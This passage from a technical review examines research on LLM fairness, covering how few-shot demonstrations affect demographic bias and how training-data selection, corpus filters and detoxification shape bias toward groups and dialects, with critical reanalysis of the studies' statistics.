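Halim and colleagues kept the jury separate from the test set and tested how large it needs to be. Using Llama 3 on Adult, they varied the number of people in the jury from 1 to 100 for each combination of group and label. Accuracy levelled off at 5 or 10 people per combination. Fairness kept improving up to about 50 per combination (200 people in total), though the gains were small beyond 25. A validation set large enough to compare accuracy can therefore be too small to compare fairness.

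### Gains on one measure and losses on another

In 4 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset in the Amazon study, example selection improved the demographic parity ratio but worsened the equalized odds ratio. With Mistral on the newer census income data, the demographic parity ratio rose from 0.86 to 0.99 while the equalized odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59. Accuracy stayed at 76%, so someone looking only at accuracy and demographic parity would have missed the drop in equalized odds.

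Such conflicts are likely whenever base rates differ between the sexes. Cherepanova and colleagues acknowledge that pursuing demographic parity may neglect other fairness criteria, but they say most of their methods could target equalized odds instead, given enough labelled data.

JUDGE suggests that a balanced jury is another solution. It also optimises demographic parity, but its equalized odds difference on the test data was much smaller than that of random examples. The balanced jury probably explains this, because the two criteria don't conflict when base rates are equal, so the search doesn't favour demonstrations that cause unequal mistakes.

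Reducing the gap for one sensitive attribute can also leave others larger. In Li and colleagues' tests on eye images, FADS had an accuracy gap of 6.4 points between ethnic groups, compared with 12.7 for demonstrations chosen for diversity. But FADS had larger gaps between women and men (3.7 points versus 1.8) and between races (7.1 versus 3.6). In a version that balanced the demonstrations by gender and race together, the largest and smallest ethnic groups' shares of the demonstrations still differed by 88 percentage points.

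### The need for group labels

All these methods need to know which group people belong to, and two of them need this even for the people they classify:

| Method | Group of each pool example | Group of each test case | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon example selection | yes | yes | 50 cases |
| SMITE | yes | yes | whole pool |
| FairICL | yes | no | whole pool |
| FADS | yes | no | whole pool |
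| JUDGE | yes | no | whole pool |

Many organisations don't record race or religion. Where they record a sensitive attribute, the Amazon method and SMITE use it to decide which examples to put in each person's prompt. Two people who differ only in sex can therefore get different prompts and predictions. Cherepanova and colleagues raise a similar concern that self-refinement can treat similar people differently, but they don't raise it about example selection.

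Leaving the attribute out of the prompt isn't an adequate substitute. When Bhaila and colleagues removed sex and gendered pronouns from balanced demonstrations, Llama 2 13B's equal opportunity gap fell only from 0.10 to 0.09. With FairICL, it was 0.03. Chhikara and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two groups at a time, as do Halim and colleagues. A search covering more groups, or several attributes at once, would need more labelled people to measure each gap.

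Someone who has all these labels can also use a conventional classifier. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, the best set of demonstrations that FCG found for COMPAS reduced GPT-4o-mini's equal opportunity gap between racial groups from 0.778 to 0.185. When the researchers adjusted the predictions of conventional classifiers to equalise error rates, the gap was 0.022, with the same accuracy of about 60%. Another option is to fine-tune a language model on the full training data, which cost an average of $8.32 and took about an hour per task.

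## Whether demonstrations amplify a model's bias or leave it in place

Most people who write a few-shot prompt use whatever labelled examples they have as demonstrations, without searching for the fairest ones. Two recent papers examine how such demonstrations affect the bias a model acquired in training, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Guo and colleagues conclude that the choice of demonstrations can amplify bias. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) conclude that the bias carries over into prompted answers in much the same pattern, whatever the demonstrations.

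### Emotions and toxic comments

Guo and colleagues started from template sentences such as "She feels happy", varying the emotion and using names and pronouns that suggest a person's sex or race. They then used GPT-3.5-turbo to make the sentences sound more natural, for a total of 8,640 sentences. The model being tested classifies the person's emotion as anger, fear, joy or sadness. In a second task, it detects toxic online comments.

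They compared four ways of choosing demonstrations: random selection, similarity, low perplexity (text to which the model assigns high probability), and a determinantal point process (DPP), which favours sets that are both relevant and varied. Most of the models, including GPT-J, Meta's OPT family and Llama 2, date from 2021 to 2023.

They measured bias in three ways:

- **AvgGF** is the gap in overall accuracy between two groups, such as women and men.
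- **MaxTG** is the largest gap in recall. It compares the groups' recall for each of the four emotions and keeps the widest gap.
- **MaxFG** is the largest gap in one kind of mistake. It compares, for example, how often the model calls sad women fearful and how often it calls sad men fearful, and keeps the widest gap over all such mistakes.

Their main illustration is OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion weights. These are its recalls for each emotion, with no demonstrations and with one random set:

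| Emotion | None: women | None: men | Demonstrations: women | Demonstrations: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Fear | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Joy | 0.83 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sadness | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Without demonstrations, the model was somewhat better at recognising sadness in men than in women. When given demonstrations, it recognised sadness in 88% of the sentences about sad women and 42% of those about sad men. It classed 54% of the sad men as fearful, compared with 8% of the sad women. Guo and colleagues infer that the demonstrations strengthened a spurious correlation between sex and emotion.

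The other three emotions changed in the opposite direction. The gap for anger shrank from 0.32 to 0.09, and the gaps for fear and joy disappeared. The average of the four gaps fell from 0.21 to 0.14. MaxTG rose all the same, from 0.32 to 0.46, because it keeps only the widest gap. If each emotion was equally common, overall accuracy rose from about 71% to 87% for women and stayed at about 73% for men, so the accuracy gap grew mainly because the model got better at classifying women's emotions. (Some of the published rates for anger don't add up to 1, so these figures are approximate.)

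### The average draw and the worst draw

That set of demonstrations appears to be the worst that Guo and colleagues drew for OPT-6.7B. Over all their random draws, the model's MaxTG averaged 0.18, and the highest value was 0.47. The table gives the same comparison for women and men under each selection method, averaged over four models:

| Selection method | Accuracy | MaxTG, average draw | MaxTG, worst draw |
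|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Low perplexity | 83% | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Similar | 87% | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| DPP | 90% | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The researchers stress that accurate prompts can still be biased, and some individual draws were both. But on average, DPP had the highest accuracy and the smallest recall gap, so there was no general trade-off between the two.

The claim that demonstrations amplify bias depends on the worst draws. Guo and colleagues also charted how each measure changed from zero-shot prompting to random demonstrations for seven models. The chart's scales suggest that average MaxTG and MaxFG mostly fell with demonstrations, while the average accuracy gap rose for some models and fell for others. The worst-draw values also moved in both directions, though Guo and colleagues emphasise the increases. Demonstrations therefore seem to have made the fairness of predictions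 less predictable without reducing it on average.

Both figures matter to someone writing a prompt. The average describes what to expect before choosing the demonstrations. But a company that uses one set of demonstrations for every customer keeps whatever gap that set produces, even if another set would have produced a smaller one.

Worst draws are hard to compare, however, because the worst result can only grow as researchers try more draws. The comparison also favours zero-shot prompting, which has no demonstrations to vary. Zero-shot results still differed between runs in this experiment, probably because each run used different test sentences. Few-shot results vary for that reason and because of the demonstrations, so their worst case would tend to be higher even if demonstrations did no harm on average.

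The test sets also seem to have been small. The published recalls mostly differ by multiples of about 0.04, which fits 25 sentences for each combination of sex and emotion, or 200 in all. Small groups inflate measured gaps, and MaxTG inflates them further by taking the largest of the four emotions' gaps. If the true recall were 0.80 for both sexes and every emotion, MaxTG would still average about 0.17. The average values in the table are between 0.13 and 0.21, so they are not evidence that the models treated women and men differently. A gap of 0.46 is harder to explain by chance, although it is the largest of a great many gaps.

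Toxicity detection showed similar swings. Ministral-8B, the newest model in the experiment (2024), was 83% to 87% accurate with every selection method. When demonstrations were chosen by similarity, its MaxFG averaged 0.15 but reached 0.56 in the worst draw. It isn't clear what MaxFG measures here. With only two possible answers, the formulas for MaxTG and MaxFG must give the same result, because the model calls a toxic comment harmless whenever it doesn't call it toxic. But the published values are 0.04 for MaxTG and 0.15 for MaxFG, so one may describe toxic comments and the other harmless ones.

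### A trained prefix as a remedy

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called ReBE (Remind with Bias-aware Embedding). It is a form of soft prompt tuning, like the one in the Amazon study, but with a different penalty for bias. The training minimises

α · L_acc + (1 − α) · L_bias

where L_acc penalises wrong answers, L_bias penalises the influence of sex or race, and α sets the balance between them. L_bias looks at the model's internal representation of each sentence. It pulls together sentences with the same emotion and different sexes, such as a sad man and a sad woman, and pushes apart sentences with the same sex and different emotions.

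The first penalty is needed to preserve accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-J with L_bias alone, the average MaxTG fell to 0.02, but accuracy fell to 26%, about the same as guessing randomly among four emotions.

When OPT-6.7B was given random demonstrations, ReBE with both penalties reduced the worst MaxTG from 0.47 to 0.32, and accuracy fell from 81% to 78%. Simpler changes did about as well. Random demonstrations with equal numbers of women and men had a worst MaxTG of 0.33, and DPP without ReBE had 0.27, with 87% accuracy. Adding ReBE to DPP lowered the worst MaxTG only slightly, to 0.25. ReBE also needs 400 labelled sentences and access to the model's internals, so choosing demonstrations better looks more practical.

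### Bias before and after prompting

Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple measured a model's bias before and after giving it a task prompt, and checked whether the same biases remained.

The main test uses WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations, one held mostly by men and one mostly by women in US labour statistics. The model has to say whom the pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was". The grammar settles the answer in half the sentences, and the correct answer for the ambiguous half is "Unknown".

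For the measurement before prompting, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two occupations as a continuation of the text. For the measurement afterwards, they asked a multiple-choice question. In both cases they calculated a *selection bias* for each of 40 occupations:

selection bias = % of the time the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male − % when it is female

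If a model picks "carpenter" in 80% of sentences with a male pronoun and 30% of those with a female one, the selection bias for carpenters is 50. A negative number means the model associates the occupation with women. The overall bias is the average of these numbers, ignoring their signs.

| Model | Before prompting | No demonstrations | Three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
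| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 27.8 | 29.2 |

Asking the question as multiple choice reduced the bias in all four models, and by more than half in Llama 3 70B. Adding three demonstrations then changed the bias by at most about two points, raising it in two models and lowering it in the other two. The published zero-shot results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error, so the comparison for one of these two models is unreliable.

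The researchers then calculated the correlation between the occupations' biases before and after prompting. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation was at least 0.94 for every model, with or without demonstrations. Versions of Mistral and Falcon that weren't trained to follow instructions had correlations of at least 0.96, so the result doesn't depend on that training.

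### Changing the number and content of demonstrations

Three demonstrations may be too few to shift a strong stereotype, and this test always used the same three. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3 8B sets of 20 to 100 demonstrations. In stereotypical sets, the pronoun matched the sex that dominates the occupation, such as a female pronoun for a nurse. Anti-stereotypical sets did the reverse. Mixed sets contained roughly equal parts of stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and ambiguous sentences, and the answer to the ambiguous ones was "Unknown". With no demonstrations, the overall bias was 27.8.

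| Demonstrations | Stereotypical | Mixed | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| 40 | 30.8 | 20.6 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 30.2 | 21.2 | 22.2 |
| 80 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 19.3 |
| 100 | 30.6 | 18.3 | 20.6 |

Stereotypical demonstrations left the bias roughly unchanged or raised it slightly. The other two kinds of demonstration reduced it by up to a third. The lowest bias score, 15.1, came from 100 anti-stereotypical demonstrations that featured the most strongly biased occupations most often. In all cases, the biases after prompting had a correlation of 0.90 or above with the biases before prompting.

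The improvement from mixed demonstrations may come partly from the model answering "Unknown" too often. About a third of those demonstrations had that answer, and a model that picks neither occupation has a selection bias of 0, even if the sentence contains the right answer. On sentences where the grammar settles the answer, accuracy fell from 94.9% with no demonstrations to 83.1% with 100 mixed ones. Anti-stereotypical demonstrations reduced accuracy less, to 90.5%.

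### Other groups

The researchers tested for other kinds of bias with BBQ-lite, a set of questions about people from different social groups. In one item, the model reads about a well-dressed friend and a casually dressed friend, one of whom played loud music all night at a party, and is asked who was the rude guest. A group's bias score is the number of times the model picks that group in answer to negative questions like this one, divided by the total number of times it picks that group. A score of 0.5 means no bias.

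These are the correlations for Llama 3 8B between bias before and after prompting:

| Category | No demonstrations | Three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Socio-economic status | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Physical appearance | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Nationality | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The highest correlations are the least informative. The one for age compares only two groups, old and not old, over five repetitions. If the same group has the higher score each time, the correlation will be close to 1 however much the gap between the groups has grown or shrunk. Sivakumar and colleagues also listed only categories with statistically significant correlations, so a category in which prompting had changed the biases unpredictably would probably not appear.

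### How both results can be true

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of a bias. Suppose a model has selection biases of 60, 30, −30 and −60 for four occupations.

| | Biases | Average size | Correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60, 30, −30, −60 | 45 | 1 |
| Every bias halved | 30, 15, −15, −30 | 22.5 | 1 |
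| Every bias moved 40 points towards men | 100, 70, 10, −20 | 50 | 1 |

The correlation measures only whether occupations keep their relative positions, so it could still be perfect if a prompt halved a model's bias or made the model favour men for nearly every occupation. In the Apple experiment, the best set of demonstrations cut the bias from 27.8 to 15.1 while the correlation was 0.91. A stable pattern of stereotypes is therefore compatible with the large differences between prompts that Guo and colleagues measured.

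It doesn't explain everything, though, because in the OPT-6.7B example the pattern of gaps also changed. Without demonstrations, the model was better at recognising anger and sadness in men, and fear and joy in women. With demonstrations, it was better at recognising anger and sadness in women, and equally good at recognising fear and joy in both sexes. The correlation between the two sets of gaps is about −0.5, but it is based on only four emotions in a draw that the researchers picked for its large gap. The example therefore shows that the pattern can change, but not how often it does.

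The Apple study's design makes such a breakdown hard to find. It used a fixed three-demonstration prompt, so results could not vary with the random draw of demonstrations. Occupations also have strong, familiar associations with men or women, while a model may associate fear with one sex only weakly, and a few examples could more easily reverse a weak association.

Sivakumar and colleagues reversed the pattern for occupations by stating false generalisations in the prompt, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. In Llama 3 8B, this changed the correlation from 0.98 to −0.62 and reduced the bias to 18.1. A milder version that said "most" instead of "all" reduced the bias to 9.3. But in Llama 3 70B, the "all" version raised the bias from 9.9 to 29.0 and lowered the correlation to −0.80. The larger model's predictions now favoured the opposite stereotypes more strongly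 than they had favoured the original ones, so a low or negative correlation isn't a sign of fairness either.

The researchers conclude that developers need to make models fairer before anyone prompts them, because no prompting method worked for every model and group. That is reasonable advice for people who train models, but the results also matter to people who can only write the prompt, because its contents can nearly halve the bias or triple it.

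### Single-sex and balanced demonstrations with images

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, September 2026) tests six somewhat newer models that take images as well as text, and repeats each experiment with five draws of demonstrations. The two newest models, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, date from 2025 and have about 8 billion weights each.

In the task with the largest effects, the model is given a picture of two people, such as a doctor and a patient, and has to continue the text "The doctor and" with "his" or "her". The picture shows the doctor's sex, which determines the right answer. Xiang and colleagues gave each model up to eight demonstrations, which showed only men, only women, equal numbers of both, or a random selection.

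The table gives the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, in percentage points, with eight demonstrations. A negative number means a higher error rate for women. The last column also gives the standard deviation over the five draws.

| Model | None | Only men | Only women | Balanced | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −9 | −85 | 9 | −50 | −32 ± 26 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −45 | −37 | 52 | 3 | 20 ± 17 |
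| Idefics3 | −8 | −51 | 32 | −15 | −21 ± 16 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 36 | −30 | 67 | 15 | 40 ± 14 |
| InternVL3.5 | −3 | −57 | 55 | −3 | 3 ± 23 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 | −64 | 42 | −11 | −9 ± 14 |

Single-sex demonstrations greatly changed Qwen3-VL's bias. With no demonstrations, it made about as many mistakes about men as about women. After eight demonstrations of men, it was wrong about 65% of the women and fewer than 1% of the men, and its overall error rate doubled from 16% to 33%. This change may resemble the third row of the earlier example, where every occupation moves towards men. But Xiang and colleagues don't report correlations between occupations, so we can't tell from their results whether the original pattern survived.

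Much of the effect may come from repetition. When all eight demonstrations show men, all eight answers are "his", and the model may simply repeat that word. The experiment can't separate this from the influence of the people in the pictures, because in this task a person's sex determines the answer. In the earlier experiments on income, by contrast, an all-female prompt could still contain equal numbers of high and low earners.

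Balanced demonstrations avoided the extremes, but they didn't reliably remove bias. The gap was much smaller than with no demonstrations for MiniCPM and Phi, almost unchanged for InternVL, and larger for the other three models. The balanced prompts always started with a man and ended with a woman, so their order could also have affected the gap.

With random demonstrations, InternVL's mean gap was only 3 points, but the standard deviation was 23. A typical prompt produced a large gap in one direction or the other, and these gaps cancelled out in the mean. The pool had equal numbers of men and women, but about three in ten random sets of eight will contain at least six people of the same sex. Balancing the demonstrations cut InternVL's standard deviation to 9 and made the results steadier for four of the six models. Five draws give only a rough estimate of the spread, but steadier results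 may be a better reason to balance a prompt than any effect on the mean.

The effects were much smaller when the models wrote captions for photographs of one person. On the main caption dataset, switching from all-male to all-female prompts changed the error rate for women by at most about 1.5 percentage points. Choosing demonstrations by similarity didn't help there, because the pool had twice as many men as women and the selected examples were mostly of men. Replacing the demonstration photographs with artificial images narrowed the gap for most models, usually by less than half a point.

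When the models answered questions about a picture, such as whether a person was sitting or standing, the sex of the people in the demonstrations made almost no difference. Xiang and colleagues conclude that gendered demonstrations affect bias only when the answer itself contains gendered language. This may hold for their tasks, but not in general. In the income predictions from Adult, changing the stated sex of the people in the demonstrations changed the gap between women and men, even though the answers contained no gendered words.

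## Choosing the text a language model is trained on

Sivakumar and colleagues advised developers to make models fairer before anyone prompts them. One way is to change the training text. Developers first *pretrain* a model on a huge corpus, mostly web pages, and then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples. The text they keep at each stage affects how often each group appears, what is written about it and whose dialect the model learns.

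Most studies of how training text affects fairness examine the text without training a model on it. The best evidence comes from a few experiments that train the same model on different versions of the text and compare its predictions across groups.

### Repeating part of pretraining with altered text

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) went back to early points in the pretraining of the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2 and repeated a short stretch with altered documents. They could do this because OLMo 2's developers had published its training text and copies of its weights saved during training.

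They tested the model on WinoBias, the set of sentences about pronouns and occupations that Sivakumar and colleagues also used. They selected sentence pairs that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the occupational stereotype and wrong when it didn't. Then they found the training documents that mentioned those occupations and swapped the stereotypical pronouns. For instance, in a document that mentioned a mostly male occupation, they changed every "he" to "she", whoever the pronoun referred to.

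After retraining, both models had a smaller accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, for both mostly male and mostly female occupations. The gap shrank more in the smaller model, where it had been larger, but it didn't disappear in either. The researchers also retrained on the unaltered text and ran each version three times. These checks matter because results varied somewhat between runs even on identical text.

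The experiment left the earlier training text unchanged, and that text may account for some of the remaining gap. The experiment also can't show whether the improvement would last until the end of pretraining. Rewriting pronouns changes the link between sex and occupation more sharply than choosing among existing documents could.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) covers all of pretraining, but with very small models. For every sentence that contained a gendered term, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus about 59% larger. The model learned some features of language more slowly at first but later almost caught up. Its gender bias, which otherwise grew steadily during training, stayed low. Duplicating the same number of randomly chosen sentences slowed learning just as much but reduced bias only slightly, so most of the benefit came from balancing the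 genders rather than from adding text.

### Fine-tuning on altered or selected examples

Fine-tuning is cheaper to repeat. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* compares versions of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on the original Adult, COMPAS and Credit data with versions fine-tuned on data that the researchers had altered in one of three ways. Correlation tuning weakens statistical links to the sensitive attribute. LTDD removes the parts of other features that are strongly associated with it, and FairMask adjusts the recorded attribute itself. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average odds difference, the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates:

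| Task | Original data | Correlation tuning | LTDD | FairMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| Adult, race | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.183 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.448 | 0.079 | 0.110 | 0.170 |
| Credit, sex | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| Credit, age | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.085 | 0.055 |

The researchers report that altering the data reduced the gaps by about 40% on average in both models and lowered accuracy by about 2%. The largest improvements were on COMPAS, where the original gaps were widest. For race, correlation tuning removed more than four-fifths of the gap, while F1 fell only from 0.670 to 0.664. On Credit, where the gaps were already small, the changes had little effect or made things worse.

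On Adult, LTDD cut the demographic parity difference between the sexes from 0.168 to 0.017, but the improvement is misleading because GPT-4o-mini reached similar selection rates by predicting a high income for hardly anyone. The published accuracy and recall imply that the model found about 65% of the high earners after fine-tuning on the original data and about 16% after LTDD. Accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.7%, and the equal opportunity gap grew from 0.055 to 0.069.

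The researchers tested each fine-tuned model three times but apparently fine-tuned it only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. These methods also edit the data, whereas a developer might only want to choose whose data to include.

*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on the answers of a random sample of people with models fine-tuned on those of a demographically balanced sample. It measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's answers and those of real people, which is 0 when the two distributions match. Fine-tuning at least halved the distance in every version, and predictions improved for every ethnic group. But including more people from minority groups didn't necessarily improve predictions for those groups. Even after balanced fine-tuning, the models still predicted White participants'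 answers best. The samples were small, so a larger balanced sample might do better.

A related experiment fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on people's responses in social-science studies. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) reports that predictions improved by 28.5% on average across demographic groups, while the gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups shrank by 10.6%. Because the error shrank more than the gap, the gap grew by roughly a quarter relative to the remaining error. The paper calls this gap the demographic parity difference, but the measure compares errors, not selection rates. The experiment only compares the model before and after fine-tuning, so it can't show which selection of people would have been fairest.

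The choice of data also affects reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train another model to give better ones. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) examines how these scores change when a short prefix mentions a gender or race. Training on the raw preference data made the scores more sensitive to such prefixes. Adding training examples with these prefixes greatly reduced the sensitivity, with little loss of performance.

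### Filters that remove minority dialects

Pretraining corpora are too large for anyone to balance by hand, so developers use automatic filters. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known audit of these filters. It examines C4, a corpus of 365 million documents from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4's developers had removed every document that contained any term on a blocklist of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

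Dodge and colleagues sorted the documents by dialect, using a classifier trained on tweets and census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read some of these and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive.

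African-American English is rare in C4 mainly because it was already scarce in the web pages that passed the other filters. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted 447,032 documents in the dialect without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, or 0.11% and 0.07% of the corpus. Across 12 corpora, the dialect made up as little as 0.007% of documents, and 0.0009% in a collection of educational text that the researchers used as a baseline.

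Newer filters have replaced word lists with models that score a document's language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of these filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove text in African-American English than text in White-aligned English.

These counts are rough. Three native speakers checked some of the C4 documents that the classifier had labelled African-American English, and found no features of the dialect in more than half. Many of these were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The share with features of the dialect was lowest, at 23%, among the documents the classifier was most confident about. Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier, so their 42% probably includes a good deal of text that wasn't in the dialect.

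More documents in a dialect may not represent its speakers well. Annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African-American English were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were companies' social-media posts that imitated the dialect.

Neither audit involved training a model, so neither shows how much the filters affect predictions. Dodge and colleagues argue that models will perform poorly on text from and about minorities if developers remove such text from the training data. This is plausible, but testing it would require training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then comparing their results across dialects.

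Developers may be able to drop some filters without making models worse overall. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that sufficiently large models, if trained for long enough, predicted text better with unfiltered Common Crawl than with filtered versions. The filtering experiments used a small pool of about 670 million tokens and didn't measure differences between groups.

### Selecting text by its attitude to a group

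Training text can mention a group often but describe it mostly negatively. Dodge and colleagues looked for a link between such descriptions and a model's bias. They tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on a model trained on C4, with 294,000 questions that each compared two ethnicities. In one example, the model was told that an Arab woman and a Jewish woman were taking classes, then asked who was a bad driver. The model's answers were among the most favourable for Jewish people and among the least favourable for Arab people.

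The text of C4 had a similar slant. In paragraphs that mentioned Jewish people, 73.2% of the words with a positive or negative tone were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mentioned Arab people. The difference was smaller in the corpus's *New York Times* articles, at 4.5 percentage points, and absent from its Al Jazeera articles. Choosing different sources would therefore change the tone of a corpus's text about a group, though the researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that the slant caused the model's bias.

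A team at IBM has since built a pipeline that makes such selection possible sentence by sentence. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, applied it to sentences from more than 3 million Common Crawl documents:

1. Search for 97 keywords that can describe a person's race, religion, nationality, disability or other protected attribute.
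2. Use a small language model to check that the keyword really describes people. This keeps "Asian visitors" and discards "Asian cuisine".
3. Use a second small model to classify the sentence's *regard*, its attitude towards the group, as positive, neutral or negative.

Both small models learned from labels produced by Mixtral, a larger language model. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have inherited Mixtral's biases.

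The team then looked for words that are both unusually common near a group and unusually likely to come with a particular attitude. For a word w, a group a and a regard r, the score is

min( p(w | a) / average of p(w | a) over groups, p(r | w, a) / average of p(r | w, a) over regards )

The first ratio compares how often the word appears with this group and with others. The second measures how strongly sentences containing both the word and the group lean towards one attitude. The score is the smaller of the two, so a word scores highly only if both ratios are high. Suppose a word is four times as common near one group as near the average group, and 80% of the sentences containing both are negative. The first ratio is 4. The average share of sentences across the three attitudes is always one-third, so the second ratio is 2.4, which is also the score for negative regard.

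When words were ranked by frequency alone, the top words for Arab people were mostly names such as "Lebanon", but when the ranking also took regard into account, the top negative word was "terrorist". Sentences about white people were negative more often than those about any other racial or ethnic group, at over 20%, with words such as "supremacist" and "racists".

Udagawa and colleagues then discarded negative sentences until at most 1% of the sentences about each group were negative. The word "supremacist" fell to 19% of its former frequency near mentions of white people. Near mentions of Arab people, "terrorist" fell to 46% and "assaults" to 26%, while "generosity" and "hospitality" became up to 12% more common.

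These reductions follow largely from the procedure. Discarding nearly all the negative sentences is bound to remove words that appear mostly in them, so the other words make up a larger share of the remaining text.

The procedure also changes how often groups appear. Reducing a group's share of negative sentences from 20% to 1% requires discarding about 96% of the negative sentences, which is 19% of all sentences about the group. A group that starts with 5% negative sentences would lose about 4% of its total to reach the same 1%. Some of the lost text is also informative. For example, the procedure could remove a report that three white men made racist comments while assaulting someone.

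Because of the cost, the team didn't pretrain a model on the selected text. Its results show that the pipeline can change word associations in a corpus, but not that a model trained on the corpus would be fairer.

### Effects on the text that models write

Selection also depends on who labels the examples. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four methods for stopping GPT-2 medium from writing toxic text. One fine-tuned the model only on comments that people had labelled nontoxic. The others used the same set of labelled comments to steer or filter the model's output.

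Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a text. Detoxification raised it on harmless tweets of all kinds, but most on tweets that were in African-American English or mentioned minorities. With one of the steering methods, perplexity increased 2.1 times for tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 times for tweets that mentioned minorities. Perplexity was already about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English before detoxification, and it was almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting of another method.

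Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the toxicity labels in the training data. People unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many genuinely toxic comments are aimed at minorities. A developer who keeps only "nontoxic" comments therefore discards a lot of harmless text in the dialect, and fine-tuning on the rest makes the model worse at the dialect. This explanation applies to all four methods, but the figures above come from steering, so they don't measure the effect of data selection alone.

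Who provides the training data can matter in newer models too. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that, across seven model architectures, models fine-tuned on women's feedback about toxicity wrote slightly less toxic text than models fine-tuned on men's. But a less toxic model doesn't necessarily make equally accurate predictions for women and men.

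### Tracing a bias to single examples

A developer could try to find and delete the particular examples that cause a bias, instead of filtering whole categories of text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) tests this for toxicity in Pythia-160M, a small open model. It ranks the training examples using influence functions, which estimate the effect of each example without retraining, then removes the highest-ranked ones and retrains the model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data made the model's output at most 10% less toxic. Removing half the data made it 33% less toxic but also made the model less fluent and less accurate.

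In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (September 2026), Vo, Dang and colleagues looked for the sources of much simpler biases. They asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. After fine-tuning on example conversations, Olmo-3-7B answered "Monarch" all 30 times. The researchers call a bias *deep* if the same answer persists when the question appears in various everyday situations, and *shallow* if it doesn't.

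This model gave a biased answer to 1,590 of 4,442 such requests. For each biased answer, Vo and colleagues searched the fine-tuning data for a similar request with a short reply containing the same answer, and checked every match by hand. A few matches were convincing, such as one where the user asks for a popular butterfly in one word and the reply is "monarch", but for most biases no single example stood out. They think the causes are probably spread over many examples.

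The search may have found so little partly because it was narrow. It covered only fine-tuning data and required nearly the same wording, but many of the deep biases were present before fine-tuning. Deep biases appeared in 9.8% of the requests before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards, while shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 25.0%. Even a good match doesn't prove that the example caused the bias. The pretrained model already answered "Monarch" 93% of the time, so deleting the butterfly example would probably have changed little.

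If thousands of examples each contribute slightly to a bias, deleting individual examples barely reduces it, and a reviewer may have no reason to delete any of them. A web page about a male carpenter, for example, is harmless in itself, but such pages create a bias because they far outnumber pages about female carpenters.

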